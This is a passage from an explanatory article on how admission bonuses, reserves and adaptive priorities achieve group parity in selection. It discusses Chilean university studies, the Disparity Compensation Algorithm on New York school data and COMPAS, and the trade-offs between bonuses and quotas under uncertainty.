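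The researchers used the older records to predict first-year grades from the admission scores, then simulated different admission policies on the 2017 applicants. The weights that best predicted first-year grades were 47.6% for high-school grades, 26.9% for natural science, 23.8% for mathematics and 1.7% for language. They added the bonuses to a score with these weights instead of the school's weights, which favor mathematics, so the results don't transfer exactly to the official score.

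They then searched for the best bonus for one group at a time, with λ set high enough to bring the disparity close to zero. The bonus was 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes, 35 for those from public schools and 9.4 for women. The top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733, depending on the group. The income bonus was more than a quarter of the gap between these scores, and the gender bonus was less than a tenth. In each case, a reserve of the right size would have selected the same people.

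The researchers plot the loss in predicted first-year grades and describe it as "little", without giving a number. They also call the gender bonus negligible, but even a small bonus can affect who is admitted to a competitive degree, because many applicants score close to the cut-off.

In a study of admissions across all Chilean university programs, Hertweck and colleagues found that small changes in scores had large effects. In 2016, the best gender bonus for the country's most prestigious program, a medical degree, would have raised women's share of places from 41% to 55%. The average admission score before bonuses would have fallen only from 801.8 to 801.2, out of a maximum of 850.

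Income bonuses would have shifted more places and lowered the average score slightly more. In 2017, low-income applicants to the same medical degree had a selection rate 19 percentage points below that of other applicants. The best bonus would have almost eliminated this gap, raising the low-income share of places from 8% to 23% and lowering the average score by 1.8 points. For the second most prestigious program, the low-income share would have risen from 15% to 34% and the average score would have fallen by 3.1 points.

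Hertweck and colleagues calculated these bonuses in hindsight from each year's own applicants, with only one program at a time using a bonus. They measured utility by the score itself, so the figures don't directly measure how the students would have done at university.

### Predicting grades below the old cut-off

The engineering study's estimate of the loss in grades depends on the assumption that scores relate to grades in the same way for students below the cut-off as for those above it. The researchers learned this relationship from past students, who had all cleared the cut-off, but the bonuses would admit students who scored below it.

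Mathioudakis and colleagues give a causal argument for using the old data. The school's decisions depended only on recorded scores, so an admitted student with given scores should be typical of all applicants with those scores. The argument applies only to combinations of scores with which the school had admitted students before. Some students had been admitted because of strong mathematics scores, though the researchers' weights would rank them lower, so the old records extend slightly below the new cut-off. Further down, the prediction relies on extending a straight line past the data.

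A program for women that the University of Chile's engineering school began in 2014 provides a partial test. The study of bonuses doesn't name the school it examined, but it is probably this one, since one of the researchers, Sergio Celis, works there. According to the engineering faculty's own report, *Informe de Actividades 2014-2016*, the program gives extra places to the 40 women at the top of the waiting list each year. Their scores are only slightly below those of regular entrants.

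Radovic Sendra, Zúñiga Irigoin and colleagues (2024), in *A siete años de una política de acción afirmativa para el ingreso*, compared 122 of these women with 2,562 regular entrants. The women's average grades in the first two years were 0.70 SD lower. Grades were 0.021 SD higher for each additional point of admission score, so the gap corresponds to about 34 points. The women were only a few points below the cut-off, but the average regular entrant was well above it.

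The gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for admission score, entry year and type of school. The women did 0.06 SD better than their scores predicted, with a margin of error from about 0.1 SD worse to 0.2 SD better. So past students' grades were a good guide just below the cut-off.

The comparison may slightly overstate how well the women did. Radovic Sendra and colleagues report grade averages for 39% of the women whose progress they tracked and 54% of the regular entrants. If students who struggled are more often missing, the women's true average would be lower relative to the regular entrants'.

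On the same figures (0.021 SD per point), the last low-income applicant to benefit from the 30-point income bonus would be expected to earn grades roughly 0.6 SD lower than the person displaced. The average for the whole class would fall much less, because most places would go to the same people with or without the bonus, and most swaps would involve a smaller gap in scores.

Radovic Sendra and colleagues also found that students from private schools earned grades 0.115 SD lower than students from public schools with the same admission scores. So performance depends slightly on background even when scores are equal, contrary to the assumption in the study of bonuses. The difference corresponds to 5 or 6 admission points, so a bonus meant only to make equal scores predict equal grades would be about that size. The parity bonus for school type was 35 points, and better prediction of grades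 can't justify the other 29 or 30. In the study of bonuses, the same check wasn't possible for income because the university's records didn't include it.

Evidence from further below the cut-off is less encouraging. The University of Chile's medical faculty admits some low-income students from public schools through a priority route. Flores-Alvarado, Pacheco Sandoval and colleagues followed 297 of them and 3,465 regular entrants who started between 2013 and 2018, in *Aproximación a las trayectorias académicas de estudiantes vulnerables*. The priority students had an average test score of 506, compared with 608 for regular entrants. They passed 73% of their courses with an average grade of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, while regular entrants passed 95% with an average grade of 5.5.

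Earlier scores and demographic differences didn't fully explain this gap. At equal scores, the priority students' odds of passing were about a ninth of the regular entrants'. The priority students' grades also rose almost twice as steeply with test scores, so a straight line fitted to the regular entrants would have predicted higher grades than the priority students earned.

The gap in test scores at the medical faculty was about three times the size of the engineering study's income and school bonuses, so the result doesn't refute that study's prediction for students who scored 30 points lower. Some of the unexplained gap may also come from differences between the faculty's eight degrees, which range from medicine to nutrition, because the model doesn't separate them. Still, a designer who wants a much larger bonus than the engineering study's would need grades from students admitted that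 far below the cut-off.

The link between scores and grades also varies between universities. Fischer and Repetto (2002), in *Método de selección y resultados académicos*, estimated the predictive power of admission criteria at the University of Chile's engineering school at above 40% for most measures of performance, after correcting for the missing grades of rejected applicants. By contrast, *Rethinking the Admission Processes to Higher Education in Engineering* found that admission indicators poorly predicted the first-year grades of 675 engineering students at a private Chilean university, so a bonus there would reduce later performance only slightly.

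## Setting bonuses for several groups or an unknown cut-off

Mathioudakis and colleagues calculated each of the Chilean engineering bonuses without accounting for the others, and got 30 points for low income, 35 for public schooling and 9.4 for women. When they calculated all three together, they got 16, 26 and 7. A low-income woman from a public school would receive 49 points from the joint bonuses, but 74 if the university added up the separate ones.

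### Why separate bonuses don't add up

The rule b = h − g gives parity for one group at one cut-off. With several groups it usually gives too many points, because many applicants belong to more than one group and receive a bonus for each. The traits also tend to occur together, so part of the gap measured for one trait comes from another. Each bonus raises the cut-off for everyone, which changes how many points the other groups need.

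Suppose 1,000 pupils apply for 100 places, and half are from low-income families. Public schools are attended by 400 of the 500 low-income pupils and 100 of the 500 better-off pupils, and the rest go to private schools. Scores have a mean of 70 for better-off pupils and 60 for low-income pupils, with an SD of 10 in both groups, whichever kind of school they attend.

The quantile rule gives 10 bonus points for low income. It also gives 5.8 points for public schooling because four in five public-school pupils are poor, even though school type itself makes no difference to scores.

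| Bonuses | Low-income selection rate | Better-off selection rate | Public-school selection rate | Private-school selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| 10 for income plus 5.8 for school | 12.9% | 7.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 for income only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding the two separate bonuses reverses the disparity on both traits, and the gap between public and private schools ends up slightly wider than before. The income bonus alone gives parity on both. It also raises the cut-off from 79.4 to 82.8, so applicants who get no bonus need 3.4 more points. If the school also wanted parity for a third group, such as English learners, it would have to calculate their bonus against the new cut-off.

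### Raising the bonuses step by step

A designer with one bonus to set can try evenly spaced values. With three bonuses and 50 possible values for each, there are 125,000 combinations, and each requires ranking the whole pool again. Mathioudakis and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. They scored each set of bonuses by the predicted grades of the students it would admit, minus a penalty for the disparity on each trait. At each step, the search tests a small increase to each bonus in turn and keeps the one that raises the score most.

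Because the search never lowers a bonus, it can't undo an early mistake. In the example above, a point for public schooling initially shifts more places than a point for low income, because many better-off public-school pupils are already close to the cut-off. If the designer counts only the two disparities and weights them equally, the search first raises the school bonus to 5.8 points. It then raises the income bonus to 6.6 and stops, because any further increase would make the combined disparity larger. Low-income and better-off pupils then have equal selection rates, but the rate is 13.2% for public-school pupils and 6.8% for private-school pupils. The right answer has a school bonus of zero, which the search can no longer reach.

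### The Disparity Compensation Algorithm

Gale and Marian's Disparity Compensation Algorithm (DCA) can lower bonuses as well as raise them. They designed it partly in response to a case in Paris, where bonuses that policymakers had set by judgment gave low-income pupils 83% of the places at one high school.

DCA measures disparity as a list (vector) of numbers, one for each trait. Each number is the trait's average among the people selected minus its average in the whole pool. For a yes-or-no trait such as low income, this is the group's share of places minus its share of candidates. (The paper's wording compares the selected with the unselected, but its formula and worked example use the whole pool.) A trait can also be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of pupils at an applicant's school who are poor. The applicant then receives the bonus multiplied by that number.

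The norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, combines the vector's entries into one number. For example, disparities of −0.3 and −0.4 give a norm of 0.5. The aim is to find the bonuses that make the norm as small as possible.

The algorithm starts from random bonuses and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of candidates, add the current bonuses to their scores, and select the top θ.
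2. Calculate the disparity vector for this sample.
3. Multiply each disparity by a step size and subtract the result from the corresponding bonus. If low-income pupils are 30% of candidates but 20% of those selected, their disparity is −0.1, and a step size of 0.2 adds 0.02 points to their bonus.
4. Reset any negative bonus to zero, since applicants could see it as a penalty.

In the two-trait example, suppose the current bonuses are 6 points for income and 3 for public schooling. Low-income pupils' share of places is still 9.5 percentage points too low, but public-school pupils' share is already 2.7 percentage points too high. The next step therefore raises the income bonus and lowers the school bonus, which the greedy search can't do.

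Gale and Marian ran 100 rounds with a step size of 1 and another 100 with a step size of 0.1. They then ran 100 refinement rounds with Adam, a standard machine-learning method that adjusts the step size for each bonus separately. Each final bonus is its average over the refinement rounds, rounded to the nearest half point. Refinement usually took about 10 seconds.

These step sizes suit the score scale they were applied to. At a step size of 1, a disparity of 0.19 moves a bonus by at most 0.19 points a round, so raising it from zero to 12 points takes at least 63 rounds. On the Chilean scale, where the bonuses are larger, a designer would need larger steps or more rounds.

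Sampling keeps the running time from growing with the size of the pool. It also suits a selector who must publish the bonuses before anyone applies, since the bonuses need to work for similar applicants next year. But it makes each step noisy. Gale and Marian used samples of 500, so at a θ of 5% each round selected only 25 pupils. The low-income share of 25 winners varies by about 9 percentage points from sample to sample by chance. Their rule of thumb is to select at least 30, which would require samples of 600.

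Averaging removes most of this noise but not all of it. The paper gives two sets of bonuses for the same data at a θ of 5%. Special-education pupils get 12 points and English learners 11.5 in one set, and 13 and 10.5 in the other. A designer should run the algorithm several times and treat differences of a point or so as noise.

### What the theorem proves

Suppose that replacing a selected candidate, q, with an unselected one, p, would reduce the norm. Gale and Marian prove that the algorithm's next step then gives more extra points to p than to q, provided that it uses the whole pool instead of a sample.

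To prove this, let D be the disparity vector, s the number of places, and Fp and Fq the lists of traits of candidates p and q. Replacing q with p changes D by (Fp − Fq)/s, which can shrink the norm only if D · (Fp − Fq) is negative. A step of size L changes each candidate's score by −L(D · F), so p gains more than q by −L × D · (Fp − Fq), which is positive whenever the swap shrinks the norm.

The theorem doesn't show that p overtakes q, that the disparity is smaller after the step, or that the steps end at the best bonuses. It also leaves out the floor at zero. Gale and Marian point out that the norm jumps whenever a candidate enters or leaves the selected set and isn't convex (bowl-shaped), so the usual guarantees for step-by-step optimization don't apply.

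A different argument, not in the paper, is a stronger reason to trust the method. Let V be the winners' average score, including bonuses, minus the average bonus in the whole pool. If the set of winners stays the same, raising a group's bonus by one point raises V by the group's disparity, which is its share of winners minus its share of the pool. The disparity vector is therefore the slope of V, and every step of the algorithm goes downhill on V.

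For any fixed set of winners, V is a straight-line function of the bonuses. Ranked selection always chooses the set with the highest total score, so V is the highest of many straight-line functions and is therefore convex, with no false low points where the algorithm could get stuck. If the algorithm uses the whole pool and gradually shrinks its steps, the bonuses approach the minimum of V. If the pool is large and the scores are fine-grained, every disparity is zero there, except that a group whose bonus is already at the floor of zero can remain over-represented. If scores are coarse, the minimum can be at a sharp corner with a sizeable disparity on either side.

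### The New York test

Gale and Marian tested the algorithm on the records of New York City seventh-graders from two school years, about 80,000 in each. They ranked the pupils with a formula that several of the city's high schools had used, weighting average grades at 55% and state test scores at 45%, and selected the top 5%. They set the bonuses using the 2016–17 records, then applied them to the 2017–18 pupils.

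The four traits in the test were low income, the need index, being an English learner and receiving special education. Low income applies to 70% of the city's pupils, and the need index is the share of pupils at an applicant's current school who have an economic need. Special education concerns disability, which discrimination law covers, while low income and the need index measure only disadvantage. In practice, the city places special-education pupils through a separate process, as Gale and Marian noted in the first version of the paper.

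| Trait | Bonus | Disparity in 2017–18 without bonuses | Disparity in 2017–18 with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | −0.240 | −0.010 |
| English learner | 11.5 | −0.105 | −0.017 |
| School's need index | 12 × the index | −0.179 | +0.005 |
| Special education | 12 | −0.191 | −0.028 |
| Norm of all four | | 0.37 | 0.034 |

The bonuses worked almost as well on the new pupils as on the pupils used to set them, for whom the norm fell from 0.377 to 0.023. Without the refinement stage, it fell only to 0.073 on the first year's data and 0.06 on the second's. However, this tests only a one-year change in a large, stable school system, and doesn't cover changes in who applies once families know about the bonuses.

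Low-income pupils had the largest disparity but received the smallest bonus, probably because the need index already covers much of the same disadvantage. A pupil at a school with an index of 0.9 gets 10.8 points from it, and one at a school with an index of 0.3 gets 3.6. In a separate run that left out the need index, the low-income bonus was 5 points. The size of a joint bonus depends on which other traits earn points, so it doesn't measure how disadvantaged a group is.

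A small group can have a large relative gap even when the norm is small. English learners are only about a tenth of the pupils, so a disparity of −0.105 means almost none of them won places without the bonuses. With the bonuses, their disparity is −0.017, which still leaves their selection rate about a sixth below the average.

Gale and Marian measured utility with normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard measure of ranking quality. It adds up the selected pupils' original scores, with less weight on lower positions, and divides by the same sum for the ranking without bonuses. An unchanged ranking scores 1, and the New York bonuses scored 0.957. The low-income share of places rose by 23 percentage points, so at least 23% of the places went to different pupils, even though nDCG fell by only about 4%. It stayed high because the pupils who gained places had scores fairly close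 to those of the pupils they displaced. Any departure from the original score order lowers nDCG, even if those scores understate some pupils' ability.

A school that finds this change too large can scale all the bonuses down together. Bonuses half as large removed about half the disparity. A school can also cap the bonuses. The algorithm then adjusts the bonuses for related traits to compensate, but a low cap leaves more disparity.

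### When the cut-off is unknown

A New York high school can't know its θ in advance. Pupils list the schools they want, schools rank their applicants, and a central matching system assigns the places. A school goes further down its list when more of its top-ranked applicants get places at schools they prefer. Since the parity bonus usually changes with θ, a bonus set for the top 5% may be wrong if the school ends up admitting the top 20%. In the New York data, bonuses set for 5% worked well at nearby cut-offs and less well at distant ones.

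When the cut-off is unknown, Gale and Marian replace the disparity at one cut-off with a weighted average of the disparities among the top 10 candidates, the top 20, the top 30 and so on. The weight for the top i candidates is 1/log₂(i + 1). It falls slowly as i grows, so the top 10 count only about 2.3 times as much as the top 250.

Averaging over all cut-offs up to half the pool gave bonuses of 13.5 points for special education, 2 for low income, 9.5 for English learners and 18.5 times the need index. Setting the bonuses for a θ of 5% gave 13, 1.5 and 10.5 points and 12 times the need index. The averaged bonuses left less disparity than the 5% bonuses at most cut-offs, but more at 5%. A school that can predict its θ fairly well should therefore set the bonuses for that value.

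At each step, the algorithm averages signed disparities across cut-offs, so a group's under-representation in the top 5% can cancel its over-representation in the top 40%. The average can therefore be near zero even when the disparity is large at some cut-offs. If the school is likely to stop at one of a few cut-offs, the designer should check the disparity at each of them.

### Comparisons with other methods

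New York mostly relies on reserves for low-income pupils. Gale and Marian simulated a single reserve covering all the disadvantaged groups and found that it reduced disparity less than the bonuses did. This is probably because the highest-scoring eligible pupils fill a shared reserve. With 70% of the city's pupils counted as low-income, many of the pupils it admitted would be neither English learners nor in special education.

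They also tested Multinomial FA\*IR, a re-ranking method from *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022). It sets a minimum share for each protected group and applies a statistical test at every position in the ranking. For instance, with one group and a minimum share of 30%, a top seven with no members of the group fails at the 10% significance level, because this would happen by chance only 8% of the time. The algorithm ranks each group separately and merges the lists, moving up a group's best remaining candidate whenever the test requires one.

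The method requires groups that don't overlap, so a designer must split the pool into every combination of traits. Zehlike and colleagues argue for this split because scores may be biased by a different amount in each combination, so the selector should compare candidates only with others in the same combination. The computation grows very quickly, because a tree of possible rankings can have up to Gᵏ branches for G groups and k places. However, the selector can reuse a finished tree.

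Gale and Marian therefore ran the comparison on a single district with 2,500 pupils. They set minimum shares only for the three worst-placed combinations of traits, as Zehlike and colleagues suggest.

| | Low income | English learner | Special education | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.262 | −0.036 | −0.179 | 0.320 |
| DCA (bonuses of 2, 9 and 5) | +0.009 | −0.011 | +0.001 | 0.014 |
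| Multinomial FA\*IR | −0.084 | −0.036 | −0.052 | 0.105 |

The paper reports a norm of 0.007 for DCA, but the norm of the three disparities in that row is 0.014, so the table above uses that figure. It is still about seven times smaller than the norm under the re-ranking method, but the comparison favors DCA because it uses the measure that DCA minimizes. Multinomial FA\*IR only guarantees that the protected combinations don't fall significantly below their minimum shares, and here it left the English learners' disparity unchanged.

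The third comparison is with an algorithm by Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*. The designer sets a maximum number of people with each trait for each top portion of the ranking, and the algorithm looks for the most valuable ranking within those limits. If no candidate has more than Δ traits, its ranking is guaranteed to have at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value and to exceed the limits by at most a factor of two. When candidates have up to three traits, the guaranteed value is only a fifth of the best, though Celis and colleagues expect the algorithm to do much better in practice. They also show that when candidates can have three or more traits, even deciding whether any ranking meets all the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

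Gale and Marian set the limits to match the disparities that DCA achieved, and the two methods then gave very similar utility. Both took about 30 seconds at a θ of 5%, but at 30% the other algorithm took about 30 minutes. It also has to re-rank each new pool, whereas a school can publish DCA's bonuses in advance and applicants can work out their own totals.

The result doesn't depend much on how Gale and Marian measure disparity. With the need index left out, minimizing the difference in shares gave bonuses of 14 for special education, 5 for low income and 11.5 for English learners. Minimizing a measure based on the ratio of selection rates gave 14, 5.5 and 12.5. Similar bonuses are expected because all these measures reach parity together. Bonuses from the averaged version also cut the gap in exposure, which gives more credit for higher positions in the ranking, to less than a fifth of its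 original size.

### Coarse scores and error rates

Gale and Marian also applied DCA to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They used the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had obtained for a 2016 investigation. Here the selected group is the defendants flagged as high-risk. Being selected hurts them, so the bonuses lower scores instead of raising them. Without bonuses, Black defendants made up a much larger share of the flagged group than of all defendants, and white defendants a smaller share. Race-based bonuses reduced these disparities considerably.

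The bonus points couldn't remove the disparities because the published scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the disparity jumps each time another score level is added to the flagged group.

In the first version of the paper, Gale and Marian simulated finer scores by assuming that the underlying scores followed a normal distribution and giving each defendant a random value from the part of it that matched their published score. The simulation shows how bonuses would work with finer scores, but it can't recover the real order of defendants who share a score.

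Gale and Marian also used this data to set bonuses that reduce gaps in error rates instead of targeting parity. They replaced the disparity vector with each group's false positive rate minus the overall rate, where the false positive rate is the share flagged among people who didn't go on to reoffend. The gaps between groups shrank over a range of cut-offs. The theorem doesn't cover this use of the algorithm.

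For a single protected group, a designer can adapt the quantile rule to target an error rate. To equalize true positive rates, the designer looks only at people who would succeed, finds the score that the same fraction of them exceeds in each group, and sets the bonus to the gap between the two scores. To equalize false positive rates, the designer does the same with people who would fail. One bonus generally can't equalize both rates.

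Sometimes one bonus nearly equalizes both true and false positive rates between groups. In Cole's invented pool of 500 applicants, her bonus of 0.83 SD gives both groups a true positive rate of just under a third and a false positive rate of about 9%.

Targeting error rates requires knowing what would have happened to everyone, including the people not selected. The COMPAS records include arrests over a two-year period, though arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending and may undercount it more in some groups than in others. A university has no first-year grades for the applicants it rejected, so it would have to predict them.

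### People with several disadvantages

All these methods give a person with two traits the sum of two bonuses, which assumes that the disadvantages add up in the same way. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on 2017 university admissions in an unnamed OECD country. The study sorted 75,000 admitted students into 12 classes by income (three levels), type of school, and whether their region was highly developed.

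The average score of the most privileged class was more than 60 points above that of the least privileged, on a scale that goes up to 850. But the gap linked to one attribute could depend on another. In highly developed regions, private-school students scored about 35 points higher than public-school students among those with high incomes, but only about 10 points higher among those with low incomes. A single public-school bonus can't match both gaps. A bonus of 35, for example, would be about 25 points too large for low-income students.

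The researchers therefore treated each class separately, maximizing the total score of the selected students minus a penalty for each class whose selection rate differs from θ. Their method always takes the highest scorers within a class, so each class in effect has its own cut-off, which is the same as giving it its own bonus. An exact algorithm finds the best solution, and a much faster greedy one found the same solution in all but one of their tests.

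If all 75,000 students had applied to one program with a θ of 5%, near-perfect parity across the 12 classes would have lowered the average score of those selected by about 10 points, compared with about 2.5 points at a θ of 50%. In eight real programs, including four medical schools, removing most of the disparity lowered the average by one or two points. These figures probably understate the loss in a full applicant pool, because the data leave out applicants whom no program admitted. They also measure utility by admission scores, not later grades.

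A theoretical model also supports treating combinations of groups separately when evaluators are biased. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* cites a Swedish study of fellowship reviews in which women without ties to the review committee received lower scores than both women with ties and men without them. In the paper's model, evaluators discount applicants twice if they belong to two disadvantaged groups. Setting minimum numbers only for each group, such as all women and all Black applicants, then recovers only part of the quality lost to bias. In one family of cases, even the best minimums of this kind lose a ninth of the total quality. Minimums for each combination, roughly in proportion to its size, recover almost all of the lost quality, and the selector doesn't need to know how strong the bias is. The result assumes that ability has the same distribution in every combination.

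Even without bias, parity for each trait doesn't guarantee parity for each combination of traits. As Cai points out, a college can meet its targets for women and for Black applicants and still admit too few Black women. One solution is to treat the combination as another group with its own target. But when many groups have targets and candidates tie at the cut-off, it is NP-hard to tell whether any way of breaking the ties meets every target. The problem remains manageable with few groups and few places.

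The number of people in each class limits how finely a designer can divide applicants. Three yes-or-no traits give eight combinations, and each added trait doubles the number. In the most competitive programs that Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues studied, some of the least privileged classes had almost no applicants. A class with one applicant has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, so the researchers ignored classes with fewer than three. But three applicants are far too few to set a bonus that will work the next year. A class needs dozens of members above its own quantile for that, and a designer without them would do better to merge the class with a similar one or pool several years of applicants.

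## Choosing between a bonus, a reserve and a re-weighted score

A selector who wants parity can use bonus points, a reserve or a re-weighted score. A reserve sets aside a number or share of the places for a group. Re-weighting changes how much each part of the score counts, without using anyone's group membership. A bonus and a reserve can produce the same winners when the selector already has everyone's scores, but they differ when the selector has to announce the rule before seeing the scores.

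### Why every bonus has a matching reserve

Mathioudakis and colleagues prove the match for large pools with finely graded scores. A similar proof works for a pool of any size if no scores are tied.

1. Start with a bonus for group B, and suppose that it gives B m of the k places. The bonus doesn't change the order within either group, so the winners are B's m highest scorers and A's k − m highest scorers. A reserve that gives m places to B and the rest to A selects the same people.
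2. Now start with that reserve and look for a bonus that matches it. The weakest B winner, with the bonus, must beat the best A loser, so the bonus must be larger than the gap between those two raw scores. The best B loser, with the bonus, must stay below the weakest A winner, so the bonus must be smaller than the gap between those two.
3. In each group, the weakest winner has a higher score than the best loser. The lower limit in step 2 is therefore always below the upper limit, and any bonus between them works.

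For the ten candidates competing for five places, a reserve of two places for B matches a bonus between 81 − 78 = 3 and 85 − 73 = 12, the same range that gave parity. If the reserve gives B fewer places than B would win on raw scores, the matching bonus is negative.

When scores are tied, a bonus can't always produce the same result as a reserve. In the example with interviewers' grades from 1 to 5, no bonus gives parity. Reserving 15 of the 30 places for each group does, because a separate lottery within each group settles the ties.

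A bonus and a reserve can select the same winners but rank them differently. With a 6-point bonus, the two B winners among the ten candidates rank second and fifth. Under a reserve that doesn't change the scores, they rank fourth and fifth. The difference matters if the highest-ranked winners get the best jobs.

Mathioudakis and colleagues state that bonuses and reserves still match when several groups overlap, but they leave out the proof. Every set of bonuses does have a matching reserve. Bonuses select the people with the highest total of raw scores and bonus points. Any other selection with the same number of winners from each group has the same total of bonus points, so its total of raw scores can't be higher. A reserve that fixes those numbers and then maximizes the raw total therefore selects the same people. But a small pool with three or more overlapping groups can have reserves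 that no set of bonuses matches.

### The order of filling reserved places

The proof uses a reserve that fixes the exact number of winners from each group. Many real reserves set aside only some places and let everyone compete for the rest, called open places. The result then depends on whether the selector fills the reserved or the open places first.

Suppose one of the five places is reserved for B. If the selector fills it first, the B candidate with 83 takes it, and the open places go to the candidates with 92, 88, 85 and 81. The same five people would have won without a reserve. If the selector fills the open places first, they go to the candidates with 92, 88, 85 and 83, and the reserved place goes to the B candidate with 78, which produces parity.

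*Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (Çelebi and Flynn, 2024) cites research showing that changing the order in which Chicago's selective schools filled reserved and open places affected 15% of students' assignments, although the reserves stayed the same size. With four groups and open places, 120 orders are possible.

The order in which places are filled also affects whether applicants can check the result. Chinese cities reserve half or more of the places at their most sought-after high schools for graduates of particular middle schools, according to *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions* (Hu and Zhang, 2025). Some cities first fill the open places, then the reserved places, and finally reopen any empty reserved places. A pupil in a reserved place can then have a higher score than one in an open place at the same school, which leads families to suspect a mistake. Shenzhen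 stopped using this method in 2022.

Hu and Zhang recommend a rule that puts pupils in open places whenever their scores are high enough and uses as few reserved places as possible. Officials can then see how many pupils needed the reserve. Many cities also limit how far the lowest score in a reserved place can fall below the lowest score in an open place, which amounts to a reserve with a maximum bonus.

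### What happens when the scores change

With a fixed bonus, the number of winners from each group can vary, whereas a reserve that fixes each group's number of places lets the difference between their cut-offs vary. In the normal-score example, B made up 30% of the candidates and trailed A by 6 points on average, and a bonus of 8.6 points gave parity at a θ of 10%. The table compares keeping this bonus with using a reserve that gives B 30% of the places, if B's mean changes the next year.

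| Gap in means | Device | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | B's share of places | Difference in cut-offs | Winners' average raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Bonus | 8.0% | 14.6% | 44% | 8.6 | 84.6 |
| 3 points | Reserve | 10% | 10% | 30% | 5.6 | 85.6 |
| 9 points | Bonus | 11.6% | 6.2% | 18% | 8.6 | 85.0 |
| 9 points | Reserve | 10% | 10% | 30% | 11.6 | 83.8 |

The old bonus creates a reverse disparity when the gap halves from 6 points to 3, and leaves B well short of parity when the gap grows to 9. The reserve keeps B's share the same in both years, but the difference between the groups' cut-offs rises from 5.6 points to 11.6. Within-group norming behaves like the reserve because it always selects the same fraction of each group.

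Changes like these also happen in practice. Walter Payton College Prep, Chicago's most selective public high school, reserves places for four tiers of neighborhoods, which are defined by measures of disadvantage such as income and adult education, not by protected group. On a 900-point scale, the cut-off for the richest tier was 58 points higher than for the poorest in 2014 and 123 points higher in 2017, according to figures in Çelebi and Flynn's paper. A 58-point bonus for the poorest tier would therefore have been far too small by 2017.

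A fixed bonus moves its recipients past more people when an exam is easy, because scores bunch together at the top. This happened in 2017 in Vietnam, where universities add points for disadvantaged applicants and that year's exam was unexpectedly easy. Some top scorers missed places at their preferred universities, and the public turned against the system.

The size of a reserve can also depend on who applies. Since 2018, France's national admissions platform, Parcoursup, has required each program to offer a minimum share of its places to students with need-based scholarships. The minimum is their share of the program's applicants plus 2 percentage points, and never less than 5%. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (Gleyo, 2025) found that the policy had a small but lasting effect on the prestige of the programs that scholarship students from the academic track entered. The effect was small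 partly because programs with few scholarship applicants had small reserves. In simulations, the additional 2 points nearly doubled the number of scholarship students who changed programs.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Çelebi and Flynn work out which device a school should choose when it doesn't know next year's scores. They call bonuses "priorities" and reserves "quotas". In their model, the school cares about the total score of the students it admits and how many are from a minority group. It values each additional minority student less as the number grows.

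In their main example, minority students' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all majority students have the same score, which varies from year to year. The school's utility is

total score + γ(x − βx²/2)

where x is the number of minority students admitted (as a share of all applicants), γ is the value of the first ones, and β determines how quickly that value falls. The last minority student admitted adds γ(1 − βx), so this value falls at a rate of γβ as x rises.

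With a bonus, a school admits more minority students in years when they score relatively well and fewer when they don't, an advantage Çelebi and Flynn call positive selection. A reserve has a guarantee effect, because it prevents swings in the number admitted. The bonus is better when κγβ is below 1 and the reserve is better when it is above 1, where κ is the minority group's share of applicants.

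As the school admits more minority students, the score of the last one admitted falls at a rate of 1/κ, while the value of admitting another falls at a rate of γβ. The school should fix the bonus points if the score falls faster, and the number of minority students admitted if the value falls faster. Martin Weitzman found the same rule in 1974 for governments choosing whether to regulate an industry's prices or its quantities. Greater uncertainty makes the choice more important but doesn't change which device is better.

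The same reasoning applies approximately to the normal-score example. Near parity, each extra percentage point in B's share of places widens the gap between the cut-offs by about 0.23 points. A designer who would give up 8.6 points for another B winner regardless of B's share should use the bonus, while one who sees no value in raising B's share above 30% should use the reserve.

If gaps of 3 and 9 points are equally likely, the average raw score over the two kinds of year is 84.8 with the bonus and 84.7 with the reserve. B's average share of places is also slightly higher with the bonus, at 31% instead of 30%, but B's share varies between 18% and 44% depending on the gap.

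Çelebi and Flynn prove that the best bonus and the best reserve are both optimal when the school has no uncertainty about the applicant pool. When the school is uncertain, a bonus is optimal for every possible pool only if the value of admitting another minority student never falls as more are admitted. A reserve is optimal only if the school fills the reserved places first, puts meeting a target above any gain in scores, and gives no credit for exceeding the target.

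### A bonus that shrinks as the group wins places

For a school between these extremes, Çelebi and Flynn propose an adaptive priority, a bonus that falls as the school admits more of a group's members. The school ranks each group's members by score and sets each person's bonus by how many people in their group scored higher. It then admits the people with the highest totals across all groups.

Suppose B's bonus in the normal-score example is 8.6 points when B has 30% of the places, and falls by 0.2 points for each percentage point that B's share rises, or rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point that it falls. If the gap in means shrinks to 3, B gets 37% of the places and the last B winner gets 7.2 bonus points. If the gap grows to 9, B gets 23% and the last B winner gets 9.9 bonus points. B's share varies about half as much as it does under the fixed bonus.

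Under an adaptive priority, an applicant's bonus depends on how many members of their group score higher. The best schedule of these bonuses depends only on how much the school values scores and representation, while the best fixed bonus and the best reserve usually also depend on a forecast of next year's scores. However, applicants can't work out their totals under an adaptive priority before the results.

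Çelebi and Flynn estimated what the method would have done at Payton between 2013 and 2017, when the school reserved 17.5% of its places for each tier and left 30% open. They assumed that the city had chosen the best possible reserve size, and inferred from this how much it valued equal representation. The resulting schedule is the same for every tier. The bonus falls from 128 points when a tier has 10% of the places to 74 at 25% and zero at 45%, so poorer tiers would receive more points only when they won fewer places.

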